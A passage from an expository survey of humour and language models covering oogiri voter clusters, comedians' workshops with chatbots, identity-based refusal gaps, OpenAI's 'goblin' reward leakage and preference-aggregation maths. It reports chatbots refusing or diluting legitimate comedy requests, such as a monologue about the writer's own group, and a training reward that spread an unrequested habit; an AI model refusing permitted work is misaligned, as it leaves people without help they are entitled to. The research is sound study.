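People found the models' answers funnier than the least popular human ones but less funny than average ones, though for Gemini the difference from average could be chance. Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a lack of empathy. This is true when they are compared with the most popular human answers, but Gemini's answers were about as relatable as average human ones. One popular human answer to the prompt "Tear a coupon to pieces and say one line" was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" It scored 3.00 for relatability, while GPT-4.1's answer, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", scored 1.25.

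The models were poor judges of funniness. The rank correlation between their ratings and people's was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Among the most popular human answers alone, it was close to zero for all three. With only four raters per answer, even a good judge would not have reached a high correlation, but noise cannot explain the last row of the table, which shows the ratings for answers that belonged to another prompt. People rated these answers very low, while GPT-4.1 rated them nearly as highly as real ones and Gemini gave them 3.29.

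Funniness was most closely linked to relatability in people's ratings and to novelty in those of all three models. The selection of answers probably contributed to this difference. It included answers to the wrong prompt, which are novel but hard to relate to, and serious answers, which are relatable enough but not novel, so the ratings of these two kinds affect both links. An earlier study of oogiri, which Sakabe and colleagues cite, found that relevance, clarity and novelty mattered most to people.

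### Grouping people by how they vote

All these comparisons treat people as one audience. For *Who Laughs with Whom?* (2026), Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues went back to Oogiri Sogo and recorded which user had cast each vote. They kept the 276 users who had cast at least 100 votes, and the 14,389 answers that had at least three votes from these users. That left 57,751 votes, or about 209 per user.

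The method represents each user as a list of 14,389 numbers, showing how many votes the user gave each answer. It gives less weight to votes for popular answers, because those votes reveal little about individual taste. It then compresses each list to 100 numbers and uses a standard clustering program to group users whose numbers are similar. Jester also grouped its visitors by their reactions to jokes, but its designers could not describe the tastes behind the groups.

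Murakami and colleagues described the tastes using 56 properties of an answer. Forty-five concern its wording, such as length, punctuation and slang. The other 11 are kinds of humour, including wordplay, parody, self-deprecation and surreal nonsense. The answer "I am in a bad mood when I wake up", to a request for the most pointless trivia in the world, counts as self-deprecation. "Every horse is newborn", to a question about slimy horse racing, counts as surreal nonsense. GPT-5.1 labelled the kinds of humour, and one of the researchers checked 110 of the labels and accepted 94.

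A Bradley–Terry model then estimates how much each property counts for a group. The competitors in this model are usually texts, but here they are the properties, which the paper calls factors. Suppose a group gives more votes to a long answer with dialogue than to a short one with slang. Length and dialogue each score a win over both shortness and slang, for four wins in all. Properties that both answers share do not count, nor do pairs of answers with equal votes.

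The model calculates a score for each factor from all these wins, and the score can be negative. A factor's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. In one group, dialogue scored +0.49 and self-deprecation −0.61. The difference is 1.10, so dialogue should beat self-deprecation in about 75% of comparisons between them.

The scores show which properties are associated with popular answers, but not whether those properties make people laugh. A winning answer counts as a win for every property it has, including any that nobody noticed.

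### Seven groups of voters

The study used seven groups, labelled C0 to C6. A shorter Japanese version, *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析* (2026), adds the number of users in each. The table lists some of the highest- and lowest-scoring factors.

| Group | Users | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 25 | dialogue, several sentences, parentheses | self-deprecation, surreal nonsense |
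| C1 | 49 | self-deprecation, objects with human feelings | names repeated from the prompt |
| C2 | 39 | self-deprecation, very short stories | names repeated from the prompt |
| C3 | 34 | parentheses, trailing dots at the end | very short stories, exaggeration |
| C4 | 43 | trailing dots, self-deprecation | slang, exaggerated phrases |
| C5 | 57 | slang, exaggerated phrases | surreal nonsense, very long answers |
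| C6 | 29 | surreal nonsense, parody | trailing dots, slang |

One prompt is to define "legacy code", old software that programmers have to keep running. One answer describes code that works although nobody knows why, and another is "code I wrote six months ago". The second is short and self-deprecating, so C1 would probably prefer it and C0 would probably prefer the first.

The score for slang, here mostly the Japanese equivalents of "lol", ranged from +0.65 in group C5 to −0.60 in group C4. Wordplay scored above zero in all seven groups, but only slightly in most of them. A pun might therefore be the best single joke for all these voters, though it might not be any group's favourite.

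Many of the largest differences between the groups concern punctuation. Trailing dots may suggest a dry or hesitant delivery that some voters enjoy, or they may be a habit of a few writers whom a group likes for other reasons.

### The group that models resemble

Murakami and colleagues next asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick the funniest of about 16 answers to each of 897 prompts. Each model did this three times, with the answers in a different order each time. The researchers calculated factor scores from the models' choices and correlated them with each group's scores.

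| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users together | −0.22 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| C0 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| C1 | 0.03 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| C2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| C3 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| C4 | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| C5 | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| C6 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.28 |

All three models came closest to C0, the smallest group, with 9% of the users. Comparing the models only with all users together would make it seem that people do not share their preferences. The models' correlations with one another, 0.74 to 0.86, were still higher than their correlations with any group.

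They may resemble C0 largely because they rate long answers highly. Several of the factors measure length, such as the number of characters, words and distinct words, so this preference counts several times in the correlation. GPT-5.1 gave the longest answers a score of +0.51, compared with −0.21 for all users. It differed sharply from C0 on self-deprecation, at +0.45 compared with −0.61.

A correlation between factor scores also does not show how often a model and a group choose the same answer. The study does not report that rate, so its figures cannot be compared with the accuracies for cartoon captions or joke cards.

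### Changing the model's persona

The models repeated the choice task while playing six personas, a man and a woman at each of the ages 20, 45 and 65. For example, the 20-year-old man was a student who watched YouTube and knew current memes. The 45-year-old woman had an office job, a husband and two children, and knew older Japanese comedy.

Playing the 45-year-old woman raised Gemini's correlation with C0 from 0.39 to 0.63, and playing the 20-year-old man raised its correlation with C3 from 0.10 to 0.34. Murakami and colleagues conclude that personas can steer a model towards a particular group. But in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, the best of nine personas raised accuracy on New Yorker captions by only three points.

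The complete results for Gemini in the Japanese version make the steering look less precise. All six personas brought Gemini closer to C0, even ones as different as the 20-year-old man (0.58) and the 65-year-old man (0.60). All six also moved it away from C5, the largest group. Using any persona seems to have mattered more than which one was used.

The other models changed less. GPT-5.1's scores as a 65-year-old woman and as a 20-year-old man had a correlation of 0.83, and no persona brought its scores noticeably closer to C1. The website does not record its users' ages or genders, so Gemini's result as a 45-year-old woman is not evidence that C0 consists of middle-aged women.

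### Votes or demographic labels

Grouping people by their votes can reveal differences in taste that demographic labels miss, such as those between two people of the same age and gender. In HaHackathon, even people of the same gender agreed little about which jokes were funny. Grouping by votes also doesn't require voters to give personal details.

The drawback is that the groups may partly reflect which prompts users voted on, not just their taste. On average, about 36 of the 276 users voted on each prompt, so a typical user voted on about 117 of the 908. If users had taken part at random, two typical users would have only about 15 prompts in common. The method records a zero whether a user rejected an answer or never saw it. Users active in the same months could therefore be grouped together simply because they voted on the same prompts. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that their method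 can confuse taste with participation.

The groups also overlap heavily. Their silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other one, was 0.025, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and about 0 means overlapping ones. Such groups can still be useful for describing a gradual range of tastes, but a different method or number of groups could easily move many users to other groups. C0, which the main finding about language models depends on, might then merge with another group.

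The small groups also make the scores uncertain. If the 25 people in C0 were as active as the rest, only about three of them voted on a typical prompt, and a single vote often decided which answer "won". Even randomly chosen groups of 25 would differ somewhat in their scores. Gultchin and colleagues compared their groups of funny-word raters with random groups, but Murakami and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They also do not test whether a group's scores predict votes that the method was not given.

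The minimum of 100 votes also limits who can benefit, whereas Jester needed only ten ratings to place a new visitor. The oogiri groups include only frequent voters, and occasional visitors may have different tastes. Age and gender are poor guides to a person's taste, but they are available before that person has voted.

The groups may not apply to other kinds of humour either. Some of the factors, such as the share of each type of Japanese character, have no equivalent in English. Oogiri answers are also very short, so a voter who dislikes answers of more than one sentence might still enjoy a long funny story.

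## Comedians who tried chatbots: whose humour the assistants left out

In the oogiri votes and the other cases so far, people judged existing jokes. A chatbot also influences which jokes get written, because it can refuse a request or return a milder version. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues had twenty professional comedians write with chatbots and then discuss the results. Most found the material bland, and some said the chatbots had refused to write or toned down jokes about the comedians' own minority groups.

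### Writing comedy with ChatGPT and Bard

The four researchers, all from Google DeepMind, ran the workshops in 2023. Ten comedians took part in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August, and ten more joined online. In each three-hour session, the comedians wrote alone with a chatbot for about 45 minutes. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5, while the online groups chose between ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Everyone then filled in questionnaires and joined a focus group that lasted about an hour.

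One questionnaire produced a Creativity Support Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a tool supports creative work. It covers factors such as enjoyment, room to explore ideas, and whether the results are worth the effort. The chatbots averaged 54.6, on a scale where 90 counts as excellent and 50 as mediocre.

The average score was 50 in Edinburgh and 60 online. With only ten people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 17 points, so the later chatbots could have been much better or no better. Improvisers, actors and dancers gave higher scores than full-time stand-up comedians, as did people who had already performed material written with AI.

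Most of the comedians enjoyed the session but were not proud of what they had written. One description of the output was "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The comedians found the chatbots useful for a quick first draft or the outline of a scene, and usually wrote the punchlines themselves.

The chatbots also adapted poorly to other cultures. One comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, but the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another set a scene in Sweden and got names that were not typically Swedish.

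Ordinary readers judged the same generation of models less harshly than professional comedians did. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, 200 people rated comic responses on a scale from 0 to 6. ChatGPT-3.5's responses averaged 2.63 and laypeople's averaged 2.20. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so a chatbot could write funnier responses than an amateur and still write nothing that a professional would perform.

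### Refused and softened material

One comedian worked on a comic monologue about Asian women, and the chatbot responded with a statement about respect and inclusion. Another pointed out that it had readily written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third comedian, whose show is about who decides what is politically correct, complained that a chatbot had removed the gay language from the material.

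The chatbots also refused to joke about some subjects. One comedian could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to say the same thing. This comedian thought such limits would mostly affect people of colour, who are more likely to want to joke about these subjects. A chatbot stopped helping a comedian who writes dark humour after it apparently mistook the jokes for signs of suicidal thoughts.

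These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Even the two monologues are not exactly comparable, because the comedians described one as being about Asian women and the other as being from a white man's perspective. The assistant might also have refused to write a monologue about white men.

The group was also unusual in that all twenty comedians already used AI in their work, and some came from the researchers' own network. Mirowski and colleagues think this probably made the scores more favourable than comedians in general would have given. On the other hand, the researchers had predicted complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, and asked about these topics in the focus groups. To protect the comedians' anonymity, they did not collect demographic data, so they cannot compare minority comedians' scores with those of the others.

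The comedians blamed safety filters, the models' training text, and later training meant to suit a broad audience. The workshops could not separate these possible causes because the comedians used finished commercial products. Each cause would need a different remedy. Adding Indian scripts to the training text might teach a model more about Indian comedy, but it would not remove a filter that blocks the word "terrorist".

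### When the speaker changes the joke

Mirowski and colleagues argue that rules against offensive language can remove the humour of the groups they are meant to protect. Members of a minority sometimes reclaim an insult by using it among themselves, or use crude language to mock people with more power. The same words can be abuse when an outsider says them. In benign violation theory, the speaker's identity can help make the violation harmless.

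An audience in a comedy club can see who is on stage and knows roughly what kind of show to expect. A chatbot has only the text of the conversation, and its developers have trained it on feedback from people who know neither the comedian nor the audience. If it avoids every joke that could be offensive coming from someone, it will also avoid jokes that a gay comedian could tell to a gay audience without hurting anyone.

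The researchers propose training models on feedback from particular communities, describing the speaker and the setting to the model, and giving artists more control over the filters. They accept that making a small community responsible for preventing harm has risks. They also acknowledge that people may find a chatbot's use of a reclaimed insult offensive even in the right context, because a chatbot belongs to no group, whereas a comedian can claim membership of one and answer to an audience for a joke about it. This objection to their proposal is stronger when a chatbot jokes in its own voice than when it drafts lines for a comedian to perform.

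*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* provides a more systematic test of whether the speaker matters to a model. Its researchers wrote 80 requests for humour from one kind of person about another, such as a joke in which an Asian speaker attacks a white person for being stupid. They then swapped the two identities and measured how much the refusal rate changed:

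refusal gap = |refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate when B jokes about A|

The table gives the gap in percentage points for four pairs. Models refused more often when the first person was joking about the second.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
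| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

In the pair with the largest gap, Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person mocked a poor one than when a poor person mocked a wealthy one. Typical gaps were smaller, since the researchers selected the pair with the largest gaps in each category. Many of the requests were openly hostile, so the results may not apply to affectionate jokes.

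These models clearly took the speaker into account, which is part of what the comedians wanted. The refusal rate was 15.6 points lower for requests that named a blind speaker than for requests that named only the target. But the figures in the table concern jokes about someone else's group, while the comedian with the monologue wanted to joke about her own. Refusals could also be common whichever group was the target. The four models other than Grok refused an average of 73% of requests for a Christian joking about Muslims and 60% for a Muslim joking about Christians.

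The researchers consider the gaps unfair, arguing that the models penalise some speakers for their identity and treat others as weak. They apply counterfactual fairness, the standard that changing only a person's identity should not change the response. Mirowski and colleagues want nearly the opposite, because they regard the speaker as part of what a joke means. A model that gives everyone the same answer must either help a wealthy person mock a poor one or refuse to help a poor person mock a wealthy one. More measurements cannot settle which standard is right.

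### Reasons for caution

A chatbot usually cannot check who is typing. If saying "I'm gay" were enough to get jokes that demean gay people, a bully could say it too. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes an example of a user who taunts a boy at school for being gay, has run out of ideas and asks for more. In the recommended reply, the assistant declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers playful jokes that put nobody down. A gay comedian writing about being bullied at school might need the same lines the bully asked for.

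Even an honest comedian cannot control where people repeat a joke. Someone may post a line from a club routine without the performer's name or the rest of the act, leaving readers with as little context as the chatbot had.

Training a model to be funnier may also make it more harmful. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, found that harmful outputs received higher humour scores across six models, even when the joke's setup was neutral. They describe a loop in which the systems that write jokes and those that score them amplify each other's bias. Human raters in HaHackathon found offensive jokes slightly less funny on average, so these humour scores may not reflect what most people enjoy.

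These are good reasons to refuse to write taunts aimed at a particular schoolchild, but weaker reasons to refuse to help an Asian woman write a monologue about Asian women. Refusing does little to protect her and denies her help that other comedians get.

### Asking for a funnier picture

Asking for humour can also change who appears in a picture. Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni noticed that ChatGPT made odd changes when they asked it to make images "funnier", such as turning a white man driving a car into an obese man in oversized glasses.

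PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* describes the experiment that followed. Two research assistants who did not know the hypothesis entered 150 descriptions of human activities, then asked for a funnier version of each image. They did this twice, producing 600 images. ChatGPT wrote a detailed description of each image, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E turned it into a picture.

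Older people, people with high body weight and people with impaired vision appeared more often in the funnier images and were often stereotyped. Women and racial minorities appeared less often. These changes seemed to come mainly from DALL-E, not from ChatGPT's descriptions.

Saumure suggests that companies have worked harder to prevent bias over race and gender, where it would cause the most controversy, than bias over age, weight or disability. The researchers studied only one system and could not observe how OpenAI had trained it, so this explanation remains a guess. It fits the comedians' experience in one respect, because a system can avoid mocking a group by leaving it out.

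Before anyone asked for humour, women appeared in 9.8% of the images and people with high body weight in none. The corresponding national figures are 50.5% and 73.6%, although PsyPost's quotation reverses them, which would make nearly three-quarters of the population female. The share of people with high body weight therefore could not fall. The fall in the share of women must be based on few images, because at most about 30 of the originals can have included a woman.

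### What the companies now ask of their assistants

The chatbots the comedians tried are now three years old, and the companies that make them have since published more about the humour they want. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 tells the assistant to use humour that suits the context. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. The approved answer compares his or her hairline to a calculus student's fading will to live, and refusing the request counts as a violation.

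The rules are stricter for race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. The assistant must not write slurs, insults or demeaning language about people on these grounds, except to discuss such language critically or for education. Users and outside developers cannot override this rule, and it has no explicit exception for people joking about their own group. It still allows some humour about these groups, so a monologue about being an Asian woman could be acceptable if it demeans nobody.

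The Model Spec is also meant to make refusals less irritating. When a user asks for racist jokes, the assistant should decline briefly, without a lecture, and offer sharp jokes of another kind. The statement about respect and inclusion that the comedian received in 2023 would probably now count as preachy. Under another rule, the assistant should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive text the user supplies. This could help comedians edit a finished routine, but the assistant must not add new forbidden material, so it could correct an offensive joke's grammar but not make the joke sharper.

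OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its products do not yet follow it fully. Repeating the workshops with current chatbots would show how much has changed for comedians.

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the company considers the risk of being too cautious as real as the risk of causing harm. This favours helping the comedian in unclear cases, though judgement is harder to predict or check than a rule. In *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, Landymore (2026) reports that former employee Jacob Coxon recalls colleagues saying a specially trained Claude had "solved humor", a claim Coxon disputed.

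### How one personality's jokes reached everyone

ChatGPT also lets users choose a personality, which gives them some of the control the comedians wanted. A personality can change the assistant's tone and how often it jokes, but under the Model Spec it cannot override the rule against demeaning protected groups.

Training one of these personalities unexpectedly affected other users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes "Nerdy", a personality instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a training reward meant to encourage this style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

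After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI later found that Nerdy, a personality users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. On average, a Nerdy response contained the word about 78 times as often as other responses did. The remaining third of the uses appeared in responses to people who had not chosen Nerdy.

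Some of those people may have been asking about fantasy games, but OpenAI also found more direct evidence that the habit had spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only when the instructions were present. The company thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples then reinforced the habit.

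A fondness for goblins harmed nobody and is a much simpler trait than a sense of humour, but the same process could presumably spread other features of a style that only some users had asked for, including the kinds of joke it favours or avoids. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this did not immediately solve the problem because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

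## What averaging the ratings does to groups of users

OpenAI's reward for one playful personality changed the answers ChatGPT gave to users who had never chosen that personality. Averaging people's ratings can also give everyone the humour of one group, even if every rating is honest and the model predicts the averages perfectly.

Suppose 100 people rate three jokes from 1 to 5. The 60 people in group A share one taste, and the 40 in group B share another.

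| Joke | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |

Y has the highest mean. Suppose the same people compare the jokes in pairs, always choosing the one they rated higher. X beats both Y and Z by 60 votes to 40, so X wins.

The mean and the vote produce different winners from the same tastes because the mean reflects how strongly people feel, while a vote counts each person once, however strong the preference. Group B feels more strongly, since its ratings of X and Y are four points apart and group A's are only two. A model trained on the means would therefore serve group B, and one trained on the votes would serve group A.

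Telling each group its favourite joke would earn an average rating of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. The best single joke for the whole crowd would earn only 3.2.

### A prediction of 63% that fits nobody

Preference models usually learn from pairwise comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the strengths that fit best are about 1.31 for X, 1 for Z and 0.76 for Y. The formula then predicts how often X beats Y:

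1.31 / (1.31 + 0.76) ≈ 0.63

The formula also predicts that X beats Z 57% of the time and that Z beats Y 57% of the time. The true figure is 60% for all three pairs, but the formula cannot give all three the same margin. If X is stronger than Z and Z is stronger than Y, the formula has to predict a larger margin for X over Y than for either of the other pairs.

The 63% is close to the crowd's 60%, but it doesn't match any one person's preferences, because members of group A always choose X over Y and members of group B never do.

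A program that turns this prediction into a choice will pick X every time. This is right for all of group A and none of group B, so the program's accuracy is 60% against individual votes and 100% against the majority label. A perfect model of each rater would get every individual vote right but would agree with the majority label only 60% of the time, because it would correctly predict that group B prefers Y.

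This matters in practice because most papers on models meant to capture disagreement still tested them against majority labels, according to a review cited in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024).

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a preference model learns when something affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. They call this missing information hidden context, and here it is the rater's group. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. A joke's Borda count is its average share of the votes when compared with each of the other jokes. Joke X has 60%, Z has 50% and Y has 40%.

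This happens because raising a joke's strength improves the fit whenever the model predicts fewer wins than the joke had. At the best fit, each joke's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins. For X, the predictions of 57 and 63 add up to 120, as do the two actual results of 60. A stronger joke always has more predicted wins than a weaker one, so the order of the strengths must match the order of the wins. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any joke any strength.

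Borda count differs from majority rule because it depends on which other jokes are in the collection. Add a weak joke, W, which group A rates 1 and group B rates 2:

| Joke | Group A | Group B | Borda count without W | Borda count with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 50% | 67% |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 40% | 60% |
| W | 1 | 2 | | 13% |

Everyone prefers both Z and Y to W, but group B prefers W to X. The model now ranks Z first, although X still beats Z by 60 votes to 40. Researchers who add bad jokes to a collection as filler could change the top-ranked joke this way without noticing.

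Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone in group A pretended to find W funnier than Z and Y, X would return to first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who know how a company will use their answers may have a reason to misreport them.

According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that giving some comparisons more weight in Bradley–Terry training can make the model follow pairwise majorities instead. That would restore X to first place even with W in the collection, but group B would still get the joke it likes least.

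Pairwise choices also don't record how strongly people feel. If group B had rated X, Z and Y as 2, 3 and 4, every vote would have been the same, but the means would have been 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, and X would have won by both methods. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone, however many there are.

One proposal is to record how long people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) builds this into a model of choice and assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide. Jokes would be a hard test, because someone may respond slowly to a joke they love if they need a moment to get it.

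The mean is not obviously fairer than a vote. Group B may enjoy Y more than group A enjoys X, or its members may just use the ends of the scale more freely, as some of Jester's users did. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the mean is clearly better. A chatbot advises students about university, and most of them are well off and would prefer not to read about grants for poor students. Training on votes would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, which would save the majority a little reading but greatly harm the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

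### Losing a group before or after the averaging

All of this happens even when the 100 raters are the right people and each has answered every question. Often the raters are the wrong people, or some of them have skipped questions.

The size of each group depends on how raters are recruited. If the future users of a joke app were 45% group A and 55% group B, Y would win both the vote and the mean, but a company that had asked these 100 raters to vote would not know that. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and more often white than the population. On small panels, chance also affects the size of each group. *CleanComedy* (2024), a collection of jokes in two languages, had five volunteers rate each joke through the messaging service Telegram. If five raters were drawn at random from a population that is 60% group A, group B would still have the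 majority on 32% of panels, which would reverse the majority label for X against Y. *CleanComedy* also publishes the individual scores and the raters' age, gender and education, so other researchers can check for such effects.

Averages also misrepresent the audience when some people rate more than others. If each member of group B voted on twice as many pairs as each member of group A, group B would supply 57% of the votes and Y would beat X. Crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how many items one person can rate. In the Spanish tweet collection of Castro and colleagues, the eleven most active raters, under 1% of the total, gave at least a tenth of the answers. In one Polish collection used by Bielaniewicz and Kazienko, 39 people supplied about 31,500 ratings. Giving each person equal weight solves this problem but makes the averages less precise, because much of the data then counts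 for less.

The way researchers treat missing answers can also change which text ranks higher. Suppose that half of group B do not understand X and choose "I don't get it" instead of giving it a 1. If the researchers drop these answers, 80 ratings remain for X, and their mean is (60 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 80 = 3.25. X then ranks above Y, whose mean is 3.2, because some people did not understand X. Counting the same answers as 0, as the HaHackathon contest did, would lower X's mean to 2.6. The choice affects some groups more than others, since Meaney and colleagues found that women and older raters more often said they did not get a joke. The simplest solution is to report separately how many people understood each text. After trial rounds, Sun and colleagues added a question about understanding to their pun study to distinguish puns that people had not understood from puns they had understood but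 not found funny.

The Bradley–Terry model gives X only a modest advantage, but a program trained to write whatever scores highest would write jokes like X every time. None would be the kind group B prefers, even though group B casts 40% of the votes. With W in the collection, the same training would favour jokes like Z, which everyone finds tolerable but nobody loves. This may partly explain why comedians found chatbots bland.

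Training against harm could have a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model only on people's choices of the less harmful of two chatbot answers. It seldom preferred a harmful answer, but it picked the more helpful of two ordinary answers only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A reward that measured only offence would presumably do no better at picking the funnier of two jokes.

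### Predicting the spread of ratings

A model can predict both a joke's average rating and how much people will disagree about it. The variance is 0 for Z and 2.16 for both X and Y, so a model that predicted variance would show that Z is a safe choice and the other two are risky.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method of this kind, distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one strength. They tried it on a collection in which some raters had chosen the more helpful chatbot answer and others the less harmful one, without labelling which standard each choice followed. The answers themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness choices alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture shows that the method detected the raters' different standards.

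They also ranked answers by the low end of the predicted range, which penalises answers that some raters might strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One of their models did so 13.4% of the time when it ranked answers by the low end. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

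This kind of caution is sensible for dangerous instructions but less attractive for comedy. It would mean choosing Z, so users would hear no jokes they hate but also none they love.

Predicting the spread also does not show who likes what. X and Y have the same variance, though they appeal to opposite groups. With pairwise votes, even the spread can be impossible to recover. One version of the method could match all three 60–40 results almost exactly by giving only X a wide range of scores, or by giving only Y one. Both answers are wrong because X and Y divide people equally.

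The same three results would appear if there were no groups and each person chose X over Y, X over Z and Z over Y six times out of ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two options cannot identify the different types of rater, and that researchers need rankings of at least three options. If the 100 people ranked X, Y and Z, only two orders would appear, making the split obvious.

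For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent method is to train on the share of raters who gave each answer instead of on the majority label. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) did this for hate speech, abuse, irony and political stance. On all four tasks, the predictions came closer to the split among raters, which is what the models had trained on. On irony, the task closest to humour, one model's distance from the human split fell from 0.655 to 0.134, where 0 means a perfect match, but its accuracy against the majority label fell from 79.1% to 74.4%. Another model improved on both measures. The models were also less confident about irony, which seems right for texts that people read differently.

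*Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the split in labels improved stance predictions when the labels came from people. When the labels came from three language models, the classifiers did no better than giving every text the same label, whether or not they were trained on the split.

### Models of individual raters

A perspectivist model, which predicts each rater's ratings separately, could in principle tell joke X to everyone in group A and joke Y to everyone in group B. Training one requires individual ratings, which many datasets no longer contain. Bielaniewicz and Kazienko added about 280,000 texts, each with a single label, from four collections to their training data. This never helped as much as combining individual ratings from several collections, even though there were only about 190,000 individual ratings.

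*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how such models treat unusual raters. The researchers ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including Gultchin and colleagues' dataset of funny words. They held back some of the ratings, had the algorithms predict them, and checked whose ratings the algorithms predicted badly.

The researchers gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who had given the same text a different rating. The algorithms did worse on people with higher scores. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the squared error grew by 2.5% of the square of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, that adds 0.4 to the squared error, enough to raise a typical error of 1 point to about 1.2 points. The result held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out.

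Group B would be at a disadvantage by this measure. On jokes X and Y, each of its members disagrees with about 61% of the other raters, compared with 40% for a member of group A, though everyone agrees completely with their own group. Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current methods are biased towards people with popular opinions. Predicting each person's ratings may therefore reduce but not remove the harm that averaging does to a minority.

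Some of the effect probably has nothing to do with minority taste. A rater who clicks at random also often disagrees with other raters, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. The study measured how often people disagreed, which does not show why.

Noise is a problem for these models in general. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If these errors are independent, a single answer goes against a person's usual preference about 15% of the time. About one in five of the people who chose Y over X on one occasion would then actually belong to group A. A model that treated every unusual answer as evidence of unusual taste would choose the wrong jokes for them.

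The best way to tell careless raters from people who merely disagree is to ask some questions twice, but few humour datasets include repeated questions. Control questions with clear answers also help.

Sparse data makes the confusion worse, since one slip matters more among three ratings than among 300. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful models share information between raters. Such a model treats a new person as fairly typical at first, then adjusts as their ratings accumulate. This protects against noise, but someone with rare tastes has to rate more jokes before the model adapts to them.

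Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between the number of ratings a person had given and the size of the error. This does not prove that extra ratings are useless, because people who give few ratings may differ in other ways from those who give many. Gultchin and colleagues also gained little by using 35 funny words per person instead of five. On some datasets in the Lowmanstone study, the mean rating of each text beat every other method. The study left out large language models because they had cost too much in early trials and predicted no better.

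### Group models and stereotypes

If one person has given too few ratings, a model can pool the ratings of similar people. Demographic groups are the easiest to form, but they can work badly.

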